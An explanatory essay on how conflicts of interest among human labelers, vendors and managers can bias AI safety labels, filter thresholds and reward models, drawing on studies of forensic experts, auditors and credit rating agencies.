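# Conflicts of interest among the people who label AI safety feedback

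## How a labeler's judgment becomes a blocked request

Developers of AI chatbots have to decide which requests their systems should refuse and which answers they should withhold. They can't write out every decision individually, so they collect examples from people called labelers. A labeler reads a request, alone or with the AI's answer, and records whether it breaks a safety rule, or reads two answers and records which is safer. Each record is a safety label. Labelers may be contractors, outside experts, the developer's own staff or employees of a vendor (a company that hires and manages labelers for the developer). Developers use the labels to train and test their safeguards, meaning anything that stops or changes an unsafe exchange, such as a filter or a trained refusal.

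Labelers are supposed to judge impartially, but whoever pays, times and scores them and decides whether to renew their contracts usually has a stake in their answers. Auditors have long had the same problem, since the companies they examine pay them. Few researchers have run experiments on safety labelers themselves, so much of the useful evidence comes from auditing and similar trades.

Following one request from start to finish shows where a labeler's interests can enter the process. Suppose a user asks, "How much paracetamol is too much?" (paracetamol is called acetaminophen in the US). The same question could come from a parent with a feverish child, a nursing student, or someone planning an overdose.

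### From guideline to label

Labelers follow a written guideline that defines what counts as a violation, so much of the decision is made before any labeler sees the question. For example, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes OpenAI's 2022 moderation system, defines the self-harm category as content that graphically describes self-harm or shows support for it. The paracetamol question does neither, so a labeler who followed that wording would not mark it as a violation. If the guideline also covered information useful for self-harm, the labeler would either mark the question as a violation or have to guess.

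Markov and colleagues reported that when instructions are imprecise, labelers fall back on their own views and label inconsistently, which makes it harder for the model to learn. To address this, staff held regular calibration sessions. They reviewed ambiguous cases and cases where the outside labelers and OpenAI's internal auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions with more examples.

Developers often collect several labels for each item. For *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), a team at NVIDIA gathered at least three labels per conversation from 12 labelers, 86,736 in all, with agreement of about 74%. Developers commonly merge such labels by majority vote. If each of three labelers errs independently one time in five, the majority errs about one time in ten (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). That gain vanishes if all three err for the same reason, as can happen when they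 share an employer.

The NVIDIA team also gave its labelers a "Needs Caution" category for ambiguous items, which would probably have included the paracetamol question. The team then trained two filters on the same labels, a "defensive" one that treated these items as unsafe and a "permissive" one that treated them as safe. In the team's test set, 148 of 1,199 items, or about one in eight, were labeled "Needs Caution". Whether those items counted as safe or unsafe depended on a choice made after the labelers had finished.

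The next step is quality control. Many labeling operations mix in reference items, whose answers someone has fixed in advance, and score labelers on them. Markov and colleagues relied on audits and found that random auditing works badly when violations are rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm, so a labeler who passed everything would agree with a perfect auditor 99.96% of the time on that category. They therefore audited 10 items per category that labelers had marked as violations and 10 that the current model rated more than 50% likely to be violations. From these they computed an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that really violate) and recall (the share of real violations that were flagged). To find remaining mistakes, they trained two models on separate halves of the data and had each score the other half. They audited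 a random portion of the items where the model and the label disagreed, and if more than 30% of that portion was mislabeled, labelers redid the whole set of disagreements.

In the F1 check, "really violates" meant that OpenAI's own auditor had said so. This is a sensible way to get consistency, but if the auditors lean one way, anyone who doesn't share that leaning will look wrong.

### From label to refusal

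Labels act on the paracetamol question by two routes, which Ghosh and colleagues call moderation and alignment.

On the first route the developer trains a filter. A classifier, usually a small and fast model, learns from the labeled examples to give each new text a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the rule. The developer picks a threshold *t* and blocks everything that scores at or above it. Decision theory offers a simple rule for choosing *t*, provided the score behaves like a true probability. Let *U* be the cost of under-blocking (allowing what should be stopped) and *O* the cost of over-blocking (stopping what should be allowed). Blocking is the better bet when

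*s* × *U* > (1 − *s*) × *O*, which gives *t* = *O* / (*O* + *U*).

Someone who thinks that helping with an overdose is 99 times as bad as turning away a worried parent should block any request that scores above 1%. Someone who thinks it is 9 times as bad should block any that scores above 10%. If the paracetamol question scores 5%, the first person blocks it and the second lets it through, even though the labels are the same.

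When unsafe messages are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. A filter that caught 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 45 correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly out of every 100,000, so about 96% of its alarms would be false. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. A wrongly blocked request is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that anyone distorted a label.

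A system can block a request without refusing it outright. When a biology classifier is triggered on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's general-access model, the system sends the request to a model with less biological ability, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a two-stage process for subjects such as self-harm, in which a fast classifier picks out anything that might belong to the subject and a slower reasoning model then checks it against a detailed written policy.

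On the second route, the labels shape how the chatbot itself answers. Labelers compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. The standard method fits the scores so that the probability of a labeler preferring answer A to answer B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. If labelers keep preferring a curt refusal to a careful reply about paracetamol, the chatbot learns to refuse more often, including on questions that no labeler saw.

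Newer versions of this process require finer judgments. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which covers the training behind OpenAI's GPT-5, replaces the yes-or-no refusal with a graded reward. The reward penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and favors helpful ones, whether the help is direct or indirect. The best answer to the paracetamol question might then be the daily maximum printed on the packet and the advice to ring a poison line if someone has exceeded it. Whoever grades such answers has to decide how unsafe each one is, which leaves more room for bias than a yes-or-no choice.

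An auditor can inspect a filter's threshold more easily than a bias that a chatbot has learned from a reward model. The threshold is a single number that a developer can record, defend and change quickly, though changing it won't fix a filter that learned from its labels to rank the wrong requests as dangerous. The reward model's bias is spread through the chatbot's weights, where nobody can read it directly, and removing it generally requires more training.

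### Who labels in 2026

Contractors still do much of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection feeds the reward route directly.

Outside experts handle subjects that require specialist knowledge. More than 170 clinicians worked on OpenAI's October 2025 mental health update. Some wrote ideal answers, some rated the safety of answers from different models, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers involving serious mental health situations.

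AI models now label content too, using written policies. An older classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of examples, whereas these models receive it with each item and reason from it. OpenAI trained its internal version by rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts, and can change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the public version scores the models against a "golden set" of labels, and acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

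People still control the guidelines, the reference items, the disputed cases and the thresholds. They make fewer of these decisions than they once made labels, but each decision affects more items. Editing one sentence in a policy, for example, can change the outcome for every item a model later evaluates under it.

The revision of Fable 5's biology filter shows these decisions in sequence. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, adding detailed exemptions for benign uses. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, developed new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and confirmed that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In the company's testing, diversions to the weaker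 model fell by about 85%. Users were expected to notice the change most on everyday health questions, such as understanding symptoms, while toxicology stayed blocked. A question about how much paracetamol harms a person could fit either category, so somebody had to decide which one applied.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone charged with making an impartial judgment, or someone who controls their work, gains from one answer, whether or not the judgment is biased. A labeler whose manager needs fewer blocked health questions by Friday has a conflict even if they apply every label scrupulously. An auditor can identify such a conflict from contracts, bonus schemes and reporting lines, without having to determine the labeler's motives.

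IESBA's international ethics code for accountants (2024) makes the same distinction, between independence of mind and independence in appearance. Independence of mind means that no compromising influence affects the conclusion. Independence in appearance is lost when the circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that someone's objectivity had suffered.

Three other things produce bad or inconsistent labels, and it is easy to mistake them for a conflict:

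- Honest disagreement. Two pharmacists read the same guideline and differ over whether the paracetamol question is a danger sign. Neither gains anything from the answer.
- Lack of skill. A labeler does not know that the maximum dose is printed on every packet, and marks the question as a request for secret knowledge. Training should fix this, and a change of employer would not.
- Random error. A tired labeler clicks the wrong box. Such slips fall in both directions, so extra labels largely wash them out.

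Errors from a conflict lean towards the answer that pays, and they should shift when the stake shifts.

Labelers often disagree honestly, so an auditor who treats every split among them as a sign of corruption will accuse many innocent people. Djordjevic, Dadlani and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate AI answers on mental health with one shared, calibrated rubric. Agreement was poor, with intraclass correlations from 0.087 to 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The clinicians in OpenAI's project did better, reaching the same verdict on whether an answer was desirable 71–77% of the time. Even that is modest, because if they had marked half the answers undesirable at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time.

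High agreement among labelers does not rule out a conflict of interest. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labeling, describes workers who give the answer they think the client wants instead of their own, because deviating leads to rejected payments and penalties. A team of such workers would have very high agreement scores. The review covers labeling in general and relies heavily on accounts from crowdwork platforms, so it doesn't show how common this habit is among safety labelers, but safety work has the conditions that produce it.

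### Five threats to independence

IESBA sorts the dangers to an accountant's judgment into five categories. They carry over to labeling with little strain.

| Threat | What it means | An example in safety labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest improperly influences the judgment | A labeler earns a bonus for matching the expected answer, and marks the paracetamol question the way the scorer probably will |
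| Self-review | Someone relies on earlier work, their own or a colleague's, without properly evaluating it | The employee who wrote the rule on medicine doses decides the appeals against that rule |
| Advocacy | Someone promotes a client's or employer's position until objectivity suffers | A vendor's manager who has promised the client a filter that "no longer blocks health questions" settles the disputed labels |
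| Familiarity | A long or close relationship breeds sympathy or easy acceptance | A pharmacist who has advised the same safety team for years approves its draft labels at a glance |
| Intimidation | Actual or perceived pressure deters someone from acting objectively | A labeler sees a colleague lose shifts after flagging many items, and starts passing the doubtful ones |

One set of facts can raise several threats at once. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, describes an accounting director whose chief executive promises sizable bonuses if the team can get into a new market, "whatever it takes". The bonus is a self-interest threat and the phrase is an intimidation threat. The guide also turns each category of threat into a question people can ask themselves, such as "What's in it for me?" or "Am I reviewing my own work?" These questions would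 be about as useful to a labeling team as to an accounts department.

IESBA's remedies are harder to apply to labelers than its categories of threats. IESBA tells accountants to eliminate the circumstances behind a threat, reduce the threat to an acceptable level, or decline the work. An accountant can appeal to their profession when a client objects, but a contractor on a labeling platform who declines the work mostly just loses the income, so the duty to act has to fall on whoever designs the job.

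### Pressure in both directions

Commercial interest sometimes favors blocking more requests, because a crude filter that over-blocks can let a company launch a model earlier. Anthropic said it used a broad biology filter because misuse could be catastrophic, but it also said that holding the model back until the safeguards improved would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In September Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin, this time for cybersecurity, and acknowledged that its classifiers would continue to block some benign uses.

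Users object to restrictions on their requests. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologized for how it restricted Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models, and had agreed to make those restrictions visible. In the same statement, the company warned that false positives might increase while it refined its classifiers, and promised to reduce them as fast as possible.

The company made these decisions openly, and nothing in them suggests that any labeler biased a judgment, but they show how quickly the label a client prefers can change. A labeler who knew what the client wanted would have been more comfortable labeling a doubtful health question "block" at launch and "allow" by August. An auditor who looks only for missed dangers would overlook harmless questions wrongly labeled "block".

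## Who gains from a label, and whether that bends honest judgment

Pressure on labelers can favor either answer, so an auditor has to work out which one it favors in a particular operation by listing everyone's interests and writing down the errors to expect from them before looking at any labels. This assumes that people who are trying to be fair still lean towards the answer that suits them or their employer. Experiments on forensic experts and auditors, along with the records of credit rating agencies, give a fair idea of how far to trust that assumption.

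### Listing the interests

Start with everyone who can change what happens to a doubtful item. Besides the labelers, that includes whoever writes the guideline, picks the reference items, settles disputes or sets the threshold. For each of them, write down:

1. What earns them money or promotion. The bonus scheme and the weekly dashboard are better guides than the job description.
2. What a wrong "block" costs them personally, and what a wrong "allow" costs them, allowing for the chance that nobody notices.
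3. Who can remove them, whether by firing them, cutting their shifts or letting a contract lapse.
4. Which way they will probably lean on a doubtful item.

Asking who can remove someone from their role reveals interests that pay records miss. Some outside evaluators test a developer's AI systems by invitation, without being on its payroll. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the developer controls the terms whether it invites the evaluators or pays them. An evaluator who wants to be invited back therefore has an interest in staying on good terms with the developer.

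The rule for setting a filter's threshold can also roughly predict how self-interest shifts labels, if we replace the harm to users with the consequences for each person involved in labeling. Suppose the guideline's writers wanted labelers to block anything with more than a 10% chance of being a violation. A team lead who has to explain every missed overdose to the client, and never hears from the worried parents, might consider a wrong "allow" 19 times as bad for them as a wrong "block". That lowers the threshold to 5%. The two thresholds give different labels only for items with a 5% to 10% chance of being a violation, so an auditor who checks only obvious cases will find nothing wrong. Hardly anyone does this calculation explicitly, but it shows which way people's guesses would lean if they favored their own interests.

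In an imaginary example, a developer is about to add a health feature to its chatbot, and early testers have complained about refusals. A vendor's labelers mark health questions "block" or "allow". Most of the reference items come from past incidents in which a dangerous request got through.

| Role | What earns them money | Cost to them of a wrong "block" | Cost to them of a wrong "allow" | Who can remove them | Likely lean |
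|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler | A rate per item, plus a bonus for matching reference items | Little, as few reference items are harmless | A lost bonus, then lost shifts | Team lead | Block |
| Team lead | A salary that depends on the team's agreement with the client's auditors | Rework, if the auditors object | Rework, if the auditors object | Vendor | Whatever the auditors chose last week |
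| Vendor | A contract due for renewal after launch | An annoyed client | A penalty, if the client finds out | Developer | Allow |
| Guideline writer | A salary on the safety team | Grumbling from the product team | Blame for a publicized overdose | Head of safety | Block |
| Product manager | A bonus for usage after launch | Lost users | Little, as the safety team takes the blame | Head of product | Allow |
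| Developer | Subscriptions and investment | Lost customers | Lawsuits, headlines and regulators | Shareholders | Allow before launch, block after a scandal |

There is no reason to expect these leans to cancel out. The labelers' caution enters the training data one item at a time, while the product manager may be able to undo that caution by getting the threshold raised. The predictions also depend on details that someone can change. If half the reference items were harmless questions, labelers would lose as much by blocking too readily as by allowing too readily, and they would have little reason to lean toward caution.

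A vendor's owners may also gain from its labels. In 2025 Meta, which develops its own AI models, invested $14 billion in Scale AI, one of the best-known labeling vendors, for a 49% stake. OpenAI, xAI and Google had been major partners of Scale. In *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, Hovde (2025) cites TIME's reporting that many in the industry saw the deal as similar to an acquisition. Some of Scale's customers questioned its neutrality and looked for other vendors.

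Confidentiality is one worry, since vendors work closely enough with developers to learn which abilities the developers are trying to improve. The effect on safety labels is harder to predict, because a rival could gain if a competitor's filter either drove users away with needless refusals or let through something scandalous. But the vendor's managers have a strong reason to keep their clients happy, since each leading developer spends about $1 billion a year on this kind of work. Hovde gives no evidence that anyone at Scale skewed a label. An auditor should record an interest like this one but leave the direction of any bias blank.

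A labeler may have strong political views about some requests, such as those for information on abortion pills. These views count as a conflict of interest only if the labeler gains from the answer, but they can produce the same consistent bias, and changing the pay scheme won't remove them. They can also affect who does the work. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. About 68% would take capital cases from any of the prosecution, the defense or the court, and 20% would take none. Another 9% would refuse only the prosecution, and none would refuse only the defense. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, the 9% averaged 2.04, compared with 3.33 among those willing to work for anyone.

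Something similar could happen when labelers can decline certain kinds of content, because those who remain could share a view that nobody screened for. The comparison is loose, since many labelers need the income too much to turn work down.

Labelers may also fear that their labels will train the model that replaces them. They gain by disagreeing with the model if the vendor keeps people only for subjects on which it does badly, but by agreeing with it if the vendor drops whoever disagrees most often. An auditor therefore has to find out how the vendor decides whom to keep before predicting the direction of any bias.

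### Experts who thought they had a side

If honest labellers also favour the answer their employer wants, a developer can't solve the problem just by catching and dismissing dishonest ones. It has to change who pays labellers, who briefs them or what they know about the client.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested this on people whose profession requires them to be impartial. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard tests of how dangerous an offender is: the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which leaves a good deal to the scorer's judgment, and the more standardized Static-99R. Three weeks later, 108 of the experts returned to score case files for $100 each. A real lawyer briefed them for about 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half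 for the defense. They all scored the same files, and Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that only four people guessed the truth.

Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that large and roughly normal scores, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, instead of the 50% expected with no gap. On the PCL-R, which has a maximum score of 40, prosecution experts gave scores about three points higher on average in each of the three main cases. Across all possible pairs of a prosecution expert and a defense expert, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, though ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%.

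Experts on both sides earned the same fee whatever score they gave, though some may have hoped for further work. They also had no long relationship with the lawyer. That makes the result relevant to labelers, who often earn a flat rate and know the client only through a briefing.

Many of the experts stayed impartial. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie stresses that most experts try to be objective and that not every participant showed bias. But the participants were poor judges of who was vulnerable to bias. When the researchers sent them their scores and asked who was most vulnerable, public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones. Asking labelers whether the client's wishes affect them would probably be just as uninformative.

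The gap was smaller on the Static-99R, which suggests that a more precise guideline would help. But experts who agree on a score can still choose how to present it. Defense evaluators were more likely to favor reporting 5-year reoffending rates, while prosecution evaluators preferred 10-year rates, according to *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*. A developer has a similar choice when it decides whether to count "Needs Caution" items as safe.

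Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case and told each one that the defense, the victim's side or the court had hired them. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants assigned to the defense put more weight on evidence against the child's statement than those assigned to the victim's side. Having participants compare rival explanations in a structured table did not remove this difference. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect on the ratings but could easily have missed a smaller one. If people's reasons shift before their conclusions do, an auditor who sees only the labels, and not the reasons for them, will miss the early signs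 of bias.

### Paying people to be accurate

Murrie's experts might have knowingly skewed their scores to please the lawyer. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to rule out that explanation by paying people to be accurate. They put 112 volunteers, mostly in their twenties, into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information. The agents first advised their clients on the price, then gave the experimenters a private valuation, which they were told to make as impartial as they could. Anyone whose valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million set by eight professors of accounting and finance earned an extra $3.

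Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had affected them, rating its influence at 4.6 out of 10, but they underestimated the effect. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a follow-up experiment, 57% of agents bet money that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were. The agents seem to have believed their own numbers, although a $3 bonus gives people little reason to drop a pretense.

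The researchers also varied how agents earned their fee. Some got a flat $9, some got a share of the outcome, and some depended on the client to award them up to $10 of further business. Having a side was enough to shift agents' private valuations, and how they were paid made no significant difference. However, with only about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, the experiment could not have detected a moderate effect of pay.

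These agents had argued for a price before they judged it, which most labelers never do. The same paper describes an experiment closer to labeling, in which 139 professional auditors from a Big Four firm judged five accounting treatments on which the rules gave no clear answer. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved 29% of the treatments, against 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. Both groups had good reason to watch for bias, because all the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after auditing Enron, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

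The gap of eight percentage points is modest, and the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly. Some of the gap may also come from auditors being stricter on behalf of an outside investor, who has reasons to be wary. Still, the result shows that a single line about who the client is can change how professionals decide doubtful cases.

### Moral seduction

Moore, Tetlock, Bazerman and colleagues had already proposed in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that auditors come to side with their clients through "moral seduction", in which pressure to slant conclusions builds up so gradually that most professionals never notice it.

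The paper starts with how companies buy audits. A company's managers choose the auditor, and they are more likely to switch after a critical report. The auditor then reads ambiguous evidence in the client's favor and looks harder for flaws in evidence against the client. Approving someone else's slanted figure is also easier than coming up with one. Each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. In the paper's example, the auditor lets through a practice at the edge of the rules in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are both taking part in a cover-up.

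A labeling team's standards could loosen gradually in much the same way. Suppose a team lead allows a borderline question about doses because the client dislikes refusals. The decision goes into the team's file of worked examples. Next month someone uses it to justify allowing a slightly more worrying question, and blocking that one would look inconsistent.

The four-year slide is a hypothesis about cases like Enron, and nobody has followed such a case from start to finish. The 2010 experiment with Big Four auditors also didn't support one part of the theory. Some auditors assessed the company's accounting before giving their own view, and others gave their own view first. If approving someone else's figure is easier, the order might have mattered, but it made no significant difference. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* separately tested eighty experienced auditors and reported an unintentional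 reluctance to issue warnings, which it attributed to a fear of pushing the client into bankruptcy. That fear could come from sympathy for the client's staff as easily as from concern about the fee.

The theory's practical advice holds up better than its details. People who don't know they are biased have no reason to write an incriminating email, so an investigator who searches for one will usually find nothing. An auditor of labels should therefore take little reassurance from not finding one.

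### Credit ratings, where the money was real

The stakes in laboratory experiments are small, and people may behave differently when their employer's income is involved. Credit rating agencies offer a way to check this, because they grade how likely borrowers are to repay and are usually paid by those same borrowers.

Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two teams at one rating agency. The ratings team dealt with the banks and graded each new CDO, a bundle of debt that banks sold to investors in slices. A surveillance team, which had no business to win, checked the CDO later using the same model. Across 355 CDOs that it checked within 180 days, the surveillance team assumed on average that the debts were about 15% more likely to fail together than the ratings team had assumed, as measured by the agency's correlation figure. It graded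 the underlying debts at least one notch worse in 37% of cases and at least one notch better in 10%.

Later downgrades supported the surveillance team's correlation figures. The more these figures exceeded the ratings team's, the more the AAA slices were downgraded in later years. The teams' differences over the quality of the underlying debts did not predict downgrades. Griffin and Tang found that the gap between the teams was not explained by changes in the bundles, the delay between reports, or the 2007 mortgage collapse. They estimate that about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA slice that failed the agency's own test when it used the surveillance figures, and that the agency had not downgraded those slices by the time of the first surveillance report. Analysts were not randomly assigned to teams, so differences in skill could matter, but the ratings team was generally thought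 to be better paid and staffed.

Strobl and Xia compared the credit ratings that companies received from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, according to the summary in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A difference in the agencies' usual rating standards would not by itself produce that pattern.

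Other researchers dispute the broader claim that investor-paid ratings are better. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that Standard & Poor's, which borrowers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, also borrower-paid, was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. However, *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* presents evidence that when Standard & Poor's gave a company a better grade than Egan-Jones did, the better grade was partly inflated. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which can help its customers get around limits on what they may hold. An auditor who uses a second group of labelers as a benchmark should therefore list that group's interests too.

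Agreement between two paid judges can also mislead. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that AAA slices of CDOs rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's were more likely to default than those rated by only one. They took this as a sign that agencies under competitive pressure were catering to their clients. Two labeling vendors bidding for the same contract could agree for the same reason.

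### Reputation, and labelers who have none

The usual reply is that reputation and professional standards keep people honest, because an audit firm or rating agency sells trust and has more to lose from exposure than from offending one client. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends borrower-paid ratings as less biased than the alternatives. It points out that even in the disrupted mortgage markets of 2008 and 2009, debts with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. That shows the agencies ranked the debts in roughly the right order, but they could still have rated all of them too generously.

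Standards clearly do some good. Even the auditors who imagined that the company had hired them rejected 71% of its accounting treatments. But Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that timing is a problem, because a lawsuit is distant and uncertain while a client's displeasure is immediate. The firm's interest in its reputation may also mean little to an employee whose career depends on keeping one account.

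Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, tested the reputation argument on loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. These increases often come at arbitrary points on the rating scale. Under a 2005 loan to Disney, a downgrade from A+ to A cost the company nothing, while a further downgrade to A− could have cost it about $225,000 a year. If agencies looked only at credit risk, the placement of these increases should not affect their decisions. But when the cost of a downgrade to the client was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a drop equal to 26% of the average rate.

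The effect was stronger for the agencies' more profitable clients, and it held when the researchers compared the same loan at different times. It stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016 and did not weaken after Standard & Poor's and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings and promised to improve. Here the bias grew with the money at stake, which is a reason not to read too much into the laboratory finding that pay made no difference.

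The restraints on auditors mostly don't apply to anonymous labelers, who sign nothing, build up no public record and belong to no professional body that could expel them. Labelers may also feel less loyalty to the client. In the follow-up experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents, those who never met their client leaned in the client's favor by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it fits the idea that contact increases loyalty. If it does, moral seduction is a greater danger for team leads, vendor managers and guideline writers, who talk to the client every week, than for the labelers they supervise.

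Labelers also make far more decisions, each with very little at stake. If 50 labelers each judge 200 items a day, and one item in eight is doubtful, as in NVIDIA's test set, they face 1,250 doubtful items daily. Suppose a hint that the client wants fewer refusals moved those decisions by eight percentage points, the same as the gap among the auditors. That would change 100 labels a day, or 2,000 in a month of 20 working days, all in the same direction. An auditor who checked any one of them would probably find it defensible.

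The eight-point figure comes from another trade, and the true figure for labelers could be higher or lower. Labelers who don't know what the client wants can't favor it, which should lower the figure. But few stay ignorant for long if their work includes reference items, because they learn which answer the client prefers each time they lose a point.

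## Setting pay and quality scores

Losing a point matters to labelers because their pay, and sometimes their job, depends on the score. A manager can pay by the task or by the hour, add a bonus for accuracy, or stop giving work to people who score badly. Each choice changes how a sensible labeler handles a doubtful item like the paracetamol question.

| Scheme | What earns more | Likely effect on a doubtful item |
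|---|---|---|
| Pay per task | Finishing more items | The labeler picks the answer that is quicker to enter |
| Hourly pay | Working more hours | The labeler takes as long as the item needs, or longer |
| Accuracy bonus | Matching whoever sets the correct answers | The labeler guesses what the scorer would say |
| Removal for low scores | Staying above the cutoff | The labeler makes the same guess with more to lose |

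### Paying for tasks or for time

A labeler paid 10 cents an item earns $18 an hour on items that take 20 seconds, but only $3 an hour on items that take two minutes because the labeler has to recheck the guideline. Labelers paid this way therefore earn less when they are careful. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between labelers, criticizes flat rates for the same reason. It recommends hourly rates based on how long the work actually takes, with higher pay for complex items.

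Pay per task might favor "block" or "allow" if the labeling form makes one faster to enter. For example, if "block" requires a category and a written reason while "allow" takes one click, labelers can earn more per hour by choosing "allow". An auditor can check this in an afternoon by timing how long each label takes to enter.

Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, a vendor's guide for AI developers, recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project. It warns that people on per-task pay rush, skim the instructions and choose short, easy items, and that developers must recalculate the price per task whenever the instructions change. But Mercor takes a fixed percentage of what labelers earn, so it makes more money when they work longer or cost more. The guide partly acknowledges this conflict by listing the temptation to recommend over-qualified people as a drawback of hourly pay. Its warnings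 about rushing are probably sound, since they match the academic review. A developer has more reason to doubt its claim that hourly pay is worth the extra cost, and could test that claim by randomly assigning labelers to hourly or per-task pay for a week.

Comparisons between pay schemes are hard to interpret when workers are not randomly assigned to them. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), outside workers earned a fee for each conversation they produced, and in-house workers earned an hourly wage. The in-house workers also did most of the reviewing, and the paper acknowledges that they may have preferred their own conversations. Any difference in quality between the groups could come from the pay, the people or the reviewing.

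### What an accuracy bonus buys

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, randomly assigned 307 people to six groups and asked them to mark building entrances in 100 photographs as barrier-free or not for someone in a wheelchair. A third of the participants got precise rules, such as that an entrance must have no steps and a ramp must have a handrail. Another third got an incomplete version that left out the handrail. The rest got only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. Half of each third could also earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct.

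People with the full rules got 85.6% right, compared with 76.8% for the incomplete rules and 74.9% for the standard. The bonus made much less difference. People who could earn it got 80.1% right, and those who couldn't got 78.2%. Within the three instruction groups, its effect was statistically significant only for people with the full rules, who got 86.7% right when they could earn it. People who could earn the bonus also spent 27% longer on each image.

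The small effect is less surprising given how little the bonus rewarded extra accuracy. Someone who is right 78% of the time already has about a 62% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10. Raising their accuracy to 80% lifts that chance to about 68%, which is worth 18 pence on average. Participants' skill may also have limited their accuracy. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that performance pay made little difference when people corrected ready-made annotations containing planted errors, and suggests that they were already doing their best.

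The result for rules needs more care because the researchers also used those rules to decide which answers were correct. A participant given only the general standard might reasonably have thought that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp with no handrail, and would have lost a point for it. Laux and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but reply that they took the rules from German building codes and that differing interpretations are undesirable in this subject anyway. That defense is fair for building accessibility, but in safety labeling people dispute the rules themselves. There, the experiment mainly supports the narrower conclusion that telling labelers exactly how you will score them makes them agree with you more, and does so more cheaply than a bonus.

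### Scoring labelers against each other

When nobody knows the correct answer, a developer can score labelers by whether they agree with each other. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which each worker gets a base payment, plus a bonus if their answer matches another worker's or that of the majority of the others.

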